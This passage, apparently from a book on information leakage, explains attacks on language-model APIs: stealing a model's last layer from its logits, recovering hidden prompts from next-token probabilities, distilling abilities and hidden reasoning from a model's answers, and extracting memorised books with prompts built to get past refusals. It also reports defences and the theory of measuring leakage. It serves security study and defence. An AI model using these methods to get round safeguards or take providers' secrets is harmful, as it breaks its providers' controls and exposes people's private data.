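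Finlayson and colleagues estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo without confirmation from OpenAI. They collected nearly 6,000 lists of scores from the model, and the singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. Because widths are usually powers of two, they guessed that the real width was 4,096 and that errors in about 500 of the lists had raised the estimate. They also guessed that the model used about seven billion parameters at a time, like most known models of that width. Both guesses are plausible, but the evidence establishes only that the width is at most about 4,650.

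### What a stolen layer is worth

The attack recovers no other layer. In Llama 7B, for example, W has about 131 million weights (32,000 × 4,096), less than 2 per cent of the model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers, because those layers are not linear. They also saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer. Finlayson and colleagues thought knowing the width would not help a competitor improve its own model.

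A full list of token scores can also identify the model that produced it, because different models produce different sets of possible logit lists. Finlayson and colleagues showed this with several versions of one small model, saved at different stages of training. A customer could use the method to check whether a provider had quietly replaced a model. If the logits for a prompt change but still fit the old model's set, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or some of the earlier layers. If they no longer fit, it has changed the last layer too. Finlayson and colleagues considered this a benefit to customers and did not think providers needed to prevent it.

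### Complete recovery of small networks

Researchers have gone much further with simpler networks, such as small image classifiers. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020), Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov approached the weights as a codebreaker would a cipher's key. They pointed out that cipher designers aim above all to resist such attacks, while neural network designers aim for accuracy.

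The method works on networks that use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Each unit in such a network applies ReLU to the weighted total of its inputs. Consider a network with one input x and one unit, whose output is

3 × ReLU(2x − 4)

The output is 0 until x reaches 2, then rises by 6 for every increase of 1 in x. An attacker who queries points on both sides of 2 can find where the slope changes and by how much. He can't tell whether the network calculates 3 × ReLU(2x − 4) or 6 × ReLU(x − 2), but it makes no difference because they always give the same output. If the network has several inputs, the change of slope in each input's direction reveals the unit's relative weights. Once he has the first layer, he can calculate its outputs and attack the second layer in the same way.

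The 2020 attack needed a manageable number of queries, but its computing time grew exponentially with the number of units. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) reduced this to polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. The researchers demonstrated their techniques on an image classifier with eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million parameters.

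Later work assumes attackers with less access and extends the attacks to other networks. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) covers networks that use a variant of ReLU and concludes that the attack still takes polynomial time when the attacker sees only the highest few scores. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) claimed polynomial time for an attacker who sees only the predicted category. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) challenged that claim, and *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) also studied extraction from the predicted category alone. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) does not assume that the attacker knows how the network's layers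 are arranged.

Large language models are much harder targets. Carlini and colleagues gave several reasons why the methods available in 2024 did not apply to them. An attacker can change an image slightly and watch the output change, but can't do this with a token. Language models also use functions other than ReLU, contain components that the attacks can't handle, return scores with limited precision, and are orders of magnitude larger than any network that researchers had extracted.

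### Recovering a hidden prompt

Scores can also reveal the prompt that produced them, including a developer's confidential instructions, because the probabilities for the next token depend on the whole prompt.

In *Language Model Inversion* (2023), Morris, Zhao and colleagues first checked how long a word continues to affect a model's next-token probabilities. They replaced a word early in a Wikipedia passage with a synonym and compared the probabilities later in the passage. The probabilities of the most likely tokens soon became almost the same, but small differences remained among the unlikely ones. These differences hardly affect what the model writes, so a reader would probably miss them, but they contain information about the earlier word.

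The researchers then trained a second language model to recover the prompt from the probabilities. They used 2.33 million prompts and kept 1 per cent for testing. The target was Llama-2 7B, whose vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so the second model received 32,000 probabilities for each prompt. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each method recovered exactly.

| Method | Basic model | Chat version |
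|---|---|---|
| Working backwards from the probabilities | 26.6 | 23.4 |
| Asking for the prompt, with the most successful of 20 wordings | 36.5 | 0 |
| Working backwards from the model's written answer | Not reported | 0 |

Asking for the prompt worked better on the basic model, although the researchers chose the best wording after seeing the test results. They had instructed the chat version to keep its prompt secret, and no wording recovered a prompt exactly, but that instruction did not protect the probabilities.

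The results were worse for prompts from other sources. On the chat version, the method recovered 8.2 per cent of a set of requests for code and 6.6 per cent of a set of general requests. It handled only prompts of up to 64 tokens, and developers' instructions can be much longer.

Nazir, Finlayson and Morris (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, used the probabilities from several successive tokens. These lists would normally be too long to process conveniently, but because the logits depend on only d numbers, the researchers could compress each list to about d numbers without losing information. They report strong results in recovering hidden instructions and conclude that next-token probabilities are considerably more vulnerable than researchers had realised.

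### Restricting the scores

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues warned them. OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the probabilities its API returned, so customers could no longer use the bias to reveal a chosen token's score. The company had already blocked a related method in 2023, when it stopped returning the probabilities of tokens in customers' own prompts.

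These changes made the attack require more queries but did not prevent it. If a customer can set a token's bias but can't see any scores, he can raise the bias until the model outputs that token. The bias needed reveals how far the token's logit was below the highest one. The best version of this method adjusts many tokens at once and needs 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when the scores are visible.

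Carlini and colleagues also calculated, on simplified assumptions, that any such method would need at least about half as many queries as theirs. The limit arises because a reply that names one of 300 tokens carries at most log₂ 300 bits, or about 8.2, and an accurate logit contains more than that.

Finlayson and colleagues noted that once someone has recovered the pattern that all of a model's logits follow, anyone they share it with can calculate a full list of logits from only d of its entries. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo with visible scores, they estimated that this would reduce the number of queries needed for a new list from 25,000 to about 800.

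Removing logit bias altogether would be more effective. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover a full list of scores without it. An attacker could send the same prompt repeatedly and count how often each token comes first, but this is impractical for rare tokens. Estimating a probability of one in a million to within about 1 per cent would mean seeing the token some 10,000 times, which would take ten billion replies. However, removing logit bias would also take away a tool that developers use to control what a model writes. Carlini and colleagues suggested offering a list of banned tokens instead, which would keep some of that control and still prevent their attack.

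They also considered changing the model or its outputs:

- Storing the weights less precisely had no effect. The attack found the width of Llama 7B just as easily when each weight had only 4 bits.
- The provider can add noise to the logits, and keep it the same whenever a customer repeats a prompt so that averaging doesn't remove it. Enough noise would prevent the attack, but it could also make the model less useful.
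- The provider can make the model look wider than it is by adding extra columns to W and multiplying them by random numbers. This made GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024 instead of 768.

Some APIs still return scores. *What do your logits know?* (2026) examined what an attacker could learn from a standard API's output, including the 20 highest logits. The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict details of the input that the model had not been asked about. The classifiers did better than chance on many of these, in some cases after training on only 100 examples. Returning only the top 20 scores therefore makes the layer harder to recover but still reveals something about the input.

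An API that returns only text can leak the prompt too. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) describes two ways an attacker might try to recover it. In one, a participant in a system that splits a model across several computers may see a single answer to someone else's prompt. In the other, a chatbot customer can send many questions and collect the answers. Customers can also use a model's answers to train another model to imitate it, without recovering any of the original's weights.

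## Written answers that reveal a model's abilities, reasoning and training text

Training a new model on another model's answers is called distillation. The new model, called the student, gains some of the abilities of the original, called the teacher, such as writing code or solving mathematical problems. Those abilities may have cost the teacher's developer far more to produce than they cost the customer to copy. Written answers can also reveal reasoning that the provider hides from customers, as well as passages from the model's training text.

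Distillation is often legitimate. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, for example. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, distinguishes this from adversarial distillation, in which an outsider gets a model's answers covertly or indirectly. The outsider often breaks the developer's terms of use, although each request may look ordinary.

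### How a student learns from answers

The training program gives the student a prompt and the teacher's answer to it. For each token in the answer, it looks at the probability q that the student gave to that token and calculates an error:

error = −ln q

The error is 1.61 if the student gave the teacher's token a probability of 0.2, and 0.69 if it gave 0.5. The program adjusts the student's weights slightly to reduce the average error, then repeats this for thousands or millions of answers. The student gradually becomes more likely to write what the teacher would have written, including in reply to new prompts that resemble the old ones.

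The teacher's own developer can learn more from each answer than an outsider who receives only text. Suppose the teacher gives one token a probability of 60 per cent and another 40 per cent. The developer can train the student to match both probabilities, while the outsider sees only one of the two tokens.

### What the student gains

Early attempts to reproduce a model's abilities by training on its answers mostly copied its style. In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters often judged the resulting answers to be about as good as ChatGPT's, but the trained models improved little or not at all on tasks that the training answers did not cover well, such as factual questions.

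Researchers later had more success with answers that included a reasoning trace, the intermediate steps that many models now write before the final answer. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek compared two ways of improving the same 32-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training program makes the successful attempts more likely, produced a model that solved 47 per cent of the problems in a mathematics competition. Distillation from DeepSeek's much larger R1 model, using about 800,000 examples, produced one that solved 72.6 per cent. R1 itself solved 79.8 per cent.

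Far fewer examples can be enough to teach a narrow skill. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained another 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from a Google model. It then solved 15 of 30 problems from the same competition, up from 8 before the training. A thousand examples can't contain much mathematics, so the student was probably learning to use knowledge it already had. This suggests that the result of distillation depends heavily on the student's earlier training.

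The student's abilities also depend partly on how many of the teacher's answers the attacker can get and how much computing power he has for training, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Reuters reached a similar conclusion after reviewing more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. According to its report, which The Straits Times carried as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), distillation can preserve selected skills in a smaller model but can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power.

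A student model trained on a teacher model's answers may not learn the teacher's safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as helping to build a weapon, but an attacker who collects useful answers to harmless questions gives the student few refusals to learn from. OpenAI and Anthropic both cite this as a reason to treat distillation as a safety problem. For example, a student that learns to find software flaws from a teacher's defensive work may also help someone exploit them.

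Answers can carry information that no reader would notice. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to like owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and trained a second copy of the same model on the lists. Before this training, the copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 per cent of the time. Afterwards, it did so about 60 per cent of the time. The effect generally disappeared when the two models came from different base models, so it probably matters less to a competitor copying another company's model.

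### The campaigns against Claude

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting Claude's answers to improve their own models. It counted over 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it said the developers had used resellers to get around this.

| Company | Exchanges | Main abilities targeted, according to Anthropic |
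|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, using software tools, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and using software tools |

Developers could use some of this material for reinforcement learning as well as direct imitation. If Claude grades a student model's attempts, for instance, the developer can use the grades as rewards. Anthropic also said that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

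Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, information attached to the requests and, in some cases, other companies' observations. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. However, it described this evidence without publishing the logs, so outsiders can't check the attribution or the totals. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion because it competes with these companies. It argued that the campaigns strengthened the case for export controls on advanced chips, which it already supported.

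Moonshot denied in July 2026 that it had created its Kimi K3 model by distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. The denial does not directly address Anthropic's earlier claim, because a company could collect Claude's answers without basing a particular model on them. The Straits Times reports that Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique and told American officials that they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property. The documents that Reuters reviewed show Chinese researchers and companies using American models' output to train Chinese ones. That makes Anthropic's account more plausible but does not confirm the three campaigns.

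### Finding the accounts

The campaigns averaged about 700 exchanges per account, which is not unusual for a programmer who uses Claude every day. The prompts could also look harmless. Anthropic gave the example of a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Any customer might send that, but Anthropic said it had seen variations of such prompts tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

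A check that judges each request separately will miss this pattern, just as access control misses a series of statistical queries that together reveal one person's salary. Anthropic therefore looks for similarities between accounts, such as repeated prompt structures, shared payment methods and synchronised timing. The resellers respond by spreading requests across more accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, replaced any that Anthropic banned, and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

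OpenAI has described a similar contest. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that the company took action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week in 2026. These numbers measure enforcement but not how much copying it prevents, because they leave out how many accounts OpenAI missed and how quickly attackers replaced the banned ones.

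### Hidden reasoning

Anthropic regards reasoning traces as the most valuable material for distillation, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. A trace shows how the model reached its result and where it corrected a mistake, while the final answer may give only the result. Providers therefore commonly show customers a summary instead of the full trace.

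In 2026, researchers recovered hidden reasoning from commercial models by sending requests that the services permitted, without breaking the encryption that protected the reasoning. They reported the flaw to the providers and could not repeat the attack afterwards, according to Tom's Hardware.

In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had stopped an effort, begun in early July, to extract its models' reasoning. It attributed a core part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, though CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) noted that the company offered no hard evidence for this. OpenAI also didn't say how often the attempts had succeeded.

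OpenAI released figures for its defences in November. *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an internal test in which automated attackers adapted to the system's replies. The table gives the average percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Reasoning the attacker wanted | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0 | 0.2 |
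| From the current request | 22.9 | 0.9 |

OpenAI designed and ran the test and reported the results itself. The comparison also changed both the model and the safeguards, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. According to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), the test used six attacking models. An attacker using a different method might do better.

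Even a success rate of 0.9 per cent could matter if attempts were cheap. Suppose attempts are independent and each success yields one trace. To collect 1,000 traces, as many as Muennighoff and colleagues used, an attacker would have needed about 1,900 attempts at the original success rate of 54 per cent, but would need about 111,000 at 0.9 per cent. The new safeguards would therefore make a small collection roughly 60 times as expensive, and the extra requests would give OpenAI more opportunities to detect the attacker's accounts.

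Anthropic made a comparable claim on 12 October, saying that new safeguards had reduced the reasoning data distillers collected from Claude by about 90 to 99 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* (2026). This figure is also self-reported. If it counts only campaigns that Anthropic detected, any successful campaign the company missed would make the defences look better than they are. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that the claim rests on internal evaluations and that Anthropic does not know how long the safeguards will withstand new techniques.

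The safeguards also affect legitimate customers. Anthropic says its filter wrongly blocks less than 0.1 per cent of legitimate requests. At that rate, a customer who sends a million requests could have up to 1,000 blocked. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests so that repeated attempts are more expensive. Some developers had to change their software to work with the new restrictions. Anthropic says it has given up trillions of tokens of paid traffic trying to stop distillation.

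### How much the exact reasoning helps

These defences matter less if a student can learn nearly as much from what remains visible. OpenAI tested this by training two copies of the same student on a teacher's coding and defensive cybersecurity work. One copy received the teacher's exact reasoning, while the other received what an ordinary customer sees: the final answers, summaries of the reasoning and the teacher's use of software tools.

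The student with the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests after this training. OpenAI then gave both students reinforcement learning. OKdiario reports that the student with the exact reasoning stayed ahead only when it could use the largest amount of computing tested to answer each question, and that the other student did better with less. Asianet Newsable mentions only that the advantage persisted at higher amounts of computing, which makes the case for hiding the reasoning sound stronger.

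OpenAI concluded that protecting reasoning can limit the transfer of abilities useful in cyberattacks. The results partly support this, particularly for attackers with plenty of computing power for answering questions. They don't show that an attacker without the exact reasoning would get a much weaker model. This too was an internal study, and OpenAI has a commercial reason to hide reasoning whether or not doing so improves safety.

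Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, present stronger evidence against relying on hidden reasoning as a defence. They argue that researchers usually test defences immediately after distillation, although a real attacker would probably continue training. When they added reinforcement learning, some defences that had seemed effective stopped working. Data that customers can easily get from current APIs improved the student's reasoning as much as the complete hidden traces.

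Imperfect data can have this effect because the student doesn't have to learn everything from the teacher. Distillation may only need to make the student good enough to solve some problems by itself, after which reinforcement learning can strengthen the methods that work. Javaheri and colleagues concluded that a defence is probably ineffective if it lets an attacker reconstruct even an approximation of the reasoning. They suggested that defences applied to a whole batch of answers could work better.

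The low success rates in OpenAI's test therefore measure how well the company protects its models' exact reasoning, not their abilities. Even if a provider hides the reasoning trace completely, the answers it sells are still useful for training other models.

### Memorised training text

A model can also memorise exact passages from its training text. Training rewards the model for predicting the next token, and for some passages the easiest way to predict correctly is to memorise them. A model is more likely to reproduce a passage if the model is large, if the passage occurs many times in the training data, or if the prompt contains a long piece of the text before it.

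In 2021, Nicholas Carlini, Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed that outsiders could extract such passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They had it generate 600,000 pieces of text and looked for ones that it had probably memorised. High probability alone was a poor guide, because the model also gave high probabilities to repetitive text. They therefore used several other tests, such as looking for passages that GPT-2 rated as very likely but that an ordinary compression program could not shrink much. They checked 1,800 candidates, partly with OpenAI's help, and found that 604 came from the training data. Some contained people's names and contact details.

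Unlike GPT-2, which simply continued text, later chatbots were trained to answer questions. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found a type of prompt that made ChatGPT stop answering normally and sometimes produce training text. They recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages for about $200. OpenAI had not published its training data, so they counted a passage as memorised only if at least 50 consecutive tokens exactly matched text in a large collection from the internet. This test misses memorised text outside that collection, but makes accidental matches unlikely.

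Researchers have since turned to whole books. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) examined models with public weights, which let them calculate the probability of a passage directly. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and multiplied the probabilities it assigned to the next 50. For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, about 42 per cent of the first Harry Potter book consisted of passages that the model would reproduce exactly at least half the time. That is a demanding test, because the model must assign an average probability of about 98.6 per cent across the 50 tokens. The models had memorised much less of most other books in the study.

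Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract books from four commercial chatbots, which have safeguards against reproducing protected text. They supplied part of a book's opening and, if the model continued it correctly, repeatedly asked for more. They measured success as the share of the book they recovered in long, nearly word-for-word blocks, in the right order. The table gives their results for the first Harry Potter book.

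| Model | Share of the book recovered (%) | Needed a prompt designed to overcome refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0 | Yes |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table doesn't rank the models by how much they had memorised. GPT-4.1, for instance, eventually refused to continue, but its weights could still contain the missing text. The results show that safeguards on a commercial chatbot did not reliably prevent extraction. They don't establish how well current models resist it, because all four models date from 2025 and their developers have since released newer ones.

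A famous novel is also an easy target, because the training data probably contains many copies and quotations of it, and the researchers could check each continuation against the book. But a private email address may appear only once, and someone looking for it has no original to check whether a convincing address in a chatbot's answer is invented. The 2021 study found that a model can memorise personal details from a single document, so the risk is real, but the rates for Harry Potter are a poor guide to its size.

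### Private training

A developer can limit memorisation by applying differential privacy to training. Abadi and colleagues described the standard method in 2016. For each training example, the program calculates how the example would change the model's weights. It shrinks any change above a fixed size, sums the changes across a large batch, and adds random noise before updating the weights. This prevents any single example from having much influence on the finished model.

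In 2025, Google used this method to train VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters. The guarantee covered each sequence of 1,024 tokens with an ε of 2. Training methods of this kind usually allow a tiny extra probability, δ, beyond the limit that ε sets. For VaultGemma, δ was about one in ten billion.

Suppose a model trained without a particular telephone number would have a one in 10 million chance of answering some prompt with it. If one training sequence contains the number, an ε of 2 allows that chance to rise by a factor of at most e², to about 7.4 in 10 million. If ten sequences contain it, the factor becomes e²⁰, about 485 million, and the guarantee no longer limits the chance. Private training therefore offers strong protection for a detail that occurs once but little for a widely copied book. It also doesn't prevent distillation, because a model's general abilities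 come from many examples.

Google gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of passages from its training data and found no detectable memorisation of the next 50. But the model was less capable, and Google said it performed about as well as ordinary models from about five years earlier. The noise added during training hides useful patterns along with individual examples, so developers need much larger batches, and therefore more computing power, for the model to learn those patterns.

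Removing duplicates from the training data is a relatively easy way to reduce memorisation. Lee and colleagues found in 2021 that it made models produce memorised text about ten times less often, but it doesn't guarantee that a model won't reproduce a particular passage. A provider can also block answers that exactly match training text. Ippolito and colleagues showed in 2022 that even a perfect filter of this kind lets through passages with small changes, such as different spacing or capital letters.

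## What the cases have in common: how leakage is defined and measured

All eight kinds of attack fit one description, which information theorists call a channel. For every secret x and every query q, the channel gives the probability of each observation y:

p(y | x, q)

A query, q, is a request to the system, such as to check a password or decrypt a number. Some attackers can choose q, but an eavesdropper has to work with the queries that other people send. The description also allows for noise, because the same secret and query can lead to different observations.

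Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a bank has recently sent a language-model service a prompt about a particular account. He sends a prompt containing the account number and times the reply. For that query, the channel might look like this:

| Secret | Fast reply | Slow reply |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's prompt is in the cache | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| The bank's prompt is not in the cache | 0.2 | 0.8 |

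If the attacker starts out thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that the prompt is in the cache, Bayes' rule gives the probability after a fast reply:

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 1/3

An ideal decoder would make this calculation for every possible secret. There are usually far too many, so real decoders use shortcuts. The table lists the eight cases in the same terms.

| Case | Secret | Permitted operation | Observation | Decoder |
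|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response times | RSA key | Send numbers for a server to decrypt | Time until the reply | Simulate each guess, or search for a prime factor |
| Power use | AES key | Have a chip encrypt data | Current drawn | Correlate with predicted numbers of 1s |
| Processor caches | Another program's key or text | Time one's own reads | Fast or slow read | Match cache lines to code or table entries |
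| Prompt caches | Another user's prompt | Send a prompt that begins with a guess | Delay, order of replies or cached-token count | Compare with a new prompt |
| Encrypted traffic | Subject or text of a conversation | Watch packets pass | Sizes and timing of packets | Classifier or language model trained on recordings |
| Statistical queries | One person's record | Ask for counts and totals | The counts and totals | Subtraction or linear programming |
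| Token scores | Last layer, or a hidden prompt | Send prompts and set logit biases | Scores of possible tokens | Matrix calculation, or a second language model |
| Written answers | Abilities, hidden reasoning or training text | Ask questions | The text | Train a student, or compare with known text |

### Noninterference

The strictest requirement for a channel is noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982. According to SRI, the Californian research institute whose staff developed the theory, one part of a system is noninterfering with another if nothing it does can influence what the other later sees. For a secret, this means that changing it leaves the attacker's view unchanged. For every query q, every observation y and any two secrets x and x′,

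p(y | x, q) = p(y | x′, q)

The rows of the channel table are then identical, so by Bayes' rule the output doesn't change the attacker's beliefs. In the example, giving the bank its own prompt cache would make the rows identical, because the attacker's chance of getting a fast reply would no longer depend on what the bank had sent.

*Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (Sabelfeld and Myers, 2003) explains that the usual proof compares two runs of a program that differ only in the secret. The comparison has to include the probability of each output. *Language-Based Security Lecture 2* (Chong) describes a program that picks a random whole number from 0 to 999, then prints a random bit if the number is 0 and the last bit of the secret otherwise. Both outputs are possible for every secret, so the program passes a test that considers only which outputs can occur. But the printed bit matches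 the last bit of the secret 99.95 per cent of the time.

Constant-time code and packets of equal size aim for noninterference in by-products. A program's answers usually can't satisfy noninterference. A login program, for example, has to accept the right password and reject the others. Even sending an encrypted message violates it, because the encrypted text depends on the message. Some versions of the definition therefore consider only attackers with limited computing power.

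Sabelfeld and Myers describe designers who tried to enforce a similar rule by labelling data while a program ran. Anything calculated directly or indirectly from a secret had to be labelled secret too. The labels spread until the system treated so much of its output as secret that it was impractical for general use.

### Stating what may be released

Practical systems need exceptions, and researchers call a deliberate exception declassification. A shop may print the last four digits of a credit card on a receipt, and an auctioneer may publish sealed bids once the auction is over. Chong writes that Andrei Sabelfeld and David Sands sorted the rules for such exceptions by what information is released, who releases it, where in the system the release happens, and when.

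Sabelfeld and Myers gave a precise definition of what a program may reveal, called delimited release. The designer lists the permitted expressions. If two secrets give the same value for every expression on the list, the attacker must not be able to tell them apart.

For the password check, the only entry on the list is whether the guess equals the password. Suppose the guess is "aaaaaaaa" and the password is either "abcdefgh" or "zbcdefgh". The guess is wrong for both, so the program should behave identically. The letter-by-letter version takes slightly longer to reject the guess for "abcdefgh", so it reveals something that isn't on the list. A version that always compares all eight letters passes this test.

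A system can satisfy delimited release even if its list of permitted releases is unsafe. If a college lists both the total of all salaries and the total excluding female computer science professors, its database meets the definition while revealing Dodd's salary. Similarly, a company that chooses to release a language model's full logits also reveals the model's width, even if it doesn't realise this.

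### Two measures of leakage

The designer of a system that has to release some information may want to measure how much it leaks. The simplest example in *Quantitative security* (2025), a set of lecture slides from Aarhus University, is a program that prints the last five bits of a random 32-bit number. The program leaks 5 bits and leaves 27 unknown. Measures of leakage agree on cases like this but can disagree sharply on others.

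The older measure uses Shannon entropy, named after the founder of information theory. If the secret has the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where Σ means adding up over all possible values. This is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions, such as "is the first letter in the first half of the alphabet?", that someone would need to identify the secret. Shannon leakage is the entropy before the observation minus the average entropy after it.

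An attacker often can't ask such questions and has to name the whole secret. Min-entropy therefore considers only his best single guess. If that guess is right with probability V, the min-entropy is −log₂ V. The leakage depends on how much the observation improves his chances:

min-entropy leakage = log₂ (chance of guessing right after the observation ÷ chance before it)

Shannon entropy and min-entropy are equal if all values are equally likely, but people choose some passwords more often than others. Suppose half of a site's users pick from 1,000 popular passwords, each equally common, and the other half use eight random letters. The attacker's best guess has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being right, so the min-entropy is 11 bits. The Shannon entropy is 24.8 bits, which could be mistaken for a sign that the attacker needs millions of guesses.

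In *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, Smith (2009) argued for min-entropy using two programs that Shannon's measure ranks in the wrong order for an attacker with one guess. Both handle a secret number whose length is a multiple of eight bits. The table shows the results for a random 64-bit number, both for these programs and for a third that Smith used for comparison.

| What the program prints | Shannon leakage (bits) | Min-entropy leakage (bits) | Chance of guessing the number in one try |
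|---|---|---|---|
| The whole number if it is divisible by 8, otherwise 1 | 8.17 | 61 | 1 in 8 |
| The last nine bits | 9 | 9 | 1 in 36 quadrillion |
| Everything except the last three bits | 61 | 61 | 1 in 8 |

Printing the last nine bits leaks slightly more by Shannon's measure than printing the whole number an eighth of the time, but few owners of a secret key would consider it worse. The average uncertainty stays high in the divisible-by-8 program because seven runs in eight reveal almost nothing, even though the remaining runs reveal the whole number.

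Min-entropy has the opposite weakness. It assigns the same 61 bits of leakage to the divisible-by-8 program and to the one that hides only three bits. An attacker allowed eight guesses can always find the number when only three bits are missing, but succeeds only about one time in eight with the divisible-by-8 program.

The number of bits leaked also depends on the measure used. The first "accepted" or "rejected" from the password check leaks less than a billionth of a bit by Shannon's measure, but a full bit by min-entropy leakage. The min-entropy figure is a full bit because testing one password and then guessing another doubles the attacker's chances, from 1 in 209 billion to 2 in 209 billion.

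### Attackers who want only part of the secret

In the bank example, min-entropy leakage is zero. Before the query, the attacker's best guess is that the prompt is not in the cache, and this guess is right 90 per cent of the time. After a fast reply, "not in the cache" is still twice as likely as "in the cache", so his guess stays the same whatever he observes. But the fast reply raises the probability that the prompt is in the cache from 10 to 33 per cent, which would be valuable to someone looking for the bank's customers.

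A gain function describes what an attacker values. It gives a score for each action he might take and each value that the secret might have. The leakage is then

log₂ (best expected score after the observation ÷ best expected score before it)

Min-entropy leakage is the special case in which the attacker scores 1 for naming the whole secret and 0 for anything else. Suppose instead that he scores 10 for correctly identifying a customer and 1 for correctly ruling someone out. His best expected score rises from 1 before the query to 1.62 with it, because he identifies the person as a customer after a fast reply and rules the person out after a slow one. The leakage is 0.70 bits.

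Gain functions can also describe an attacker who wants only part of a secret. If he scores 1 for naming the password's first letter correctly, one password guess with exact timing doubles his expected score from 1/26 to 2/26, a leak of 1 bit. Without the timing, the same guess leaks practically nothing about that letter.

Many attacks on language models have to be measured this way, because an eavesdropper may care only about a conversation's subject, and a thief may be satisfied with approximate weights.

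### The capacity bound

For many systems, a designer can bound the leakage without knowing the attacker's beliefs or skill. If a deterministic program can produce only m different observations in reply to a query, the query leaks at most log₂ m bits.

Min-entropy leakage is at most log₂ m, where m is the number of possible observations. The attacker guesses one secret after each observation, so he can be right about at most m secrets. His chance of success is therefore at most m times what it was before the observation, when his best guess was the most likely secret. Shannon leakage has the same limit because an observation can't reveal more bits about the secret than it contains, and one of m possibilities contains at most log₂ m bits. Smith proved that min-entropy leakage is exactly log₂ m if all values of the secret are equally likely.

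The limit also holds for noisy systems, but there it is often possible to do better. The largest possible min-entropy leakage is

log₂ (sum over all observations y of the largest p(y | x, q) for any x)

In the bank's channel, the largest probabilities in the two columns are 0.9 and 0.8. They add up to 1.7, so one timing leaks at most 0.77 bits instead of 1.

With exact timing, a guess at the eight-letter password has nine possible outcomes. The program either accepts it or rejects it after zero to seven matching letters. Each guess therefore reveals at most log₂ 9 bits, or about 3.17. The password holds 37.6 bits, and 37.6 divided by 3.17 is 11.9, so no attack can guarantee finding it in fewer than 12 guesses.

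The simple attack takes up to 208 guesses. An attacker could save a few by not testing the 26th letter once the other 25 have failed, but could not get close to the bound of 12. Every guess except the last fails at one letter and rules out only that letter in that position. In the worst case, the attacker has to rule out 25 letters in each of eight positions and then log in, which takes 201 guesses. The bound is much lower because it allows for nine equally likely outcomes per guess, whereas the first guess fails at the first letter 25 times out of 26.

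The bound can be even less accurate. If the program returns only "accepted" or "rejected", each guess leaks at most one bit, so the attacker needs at least 38 guesses but may need 209 billion. A capacity bound can rule out an attack within a given number of queries, but a low bound doesn't show that a fast attack exists.

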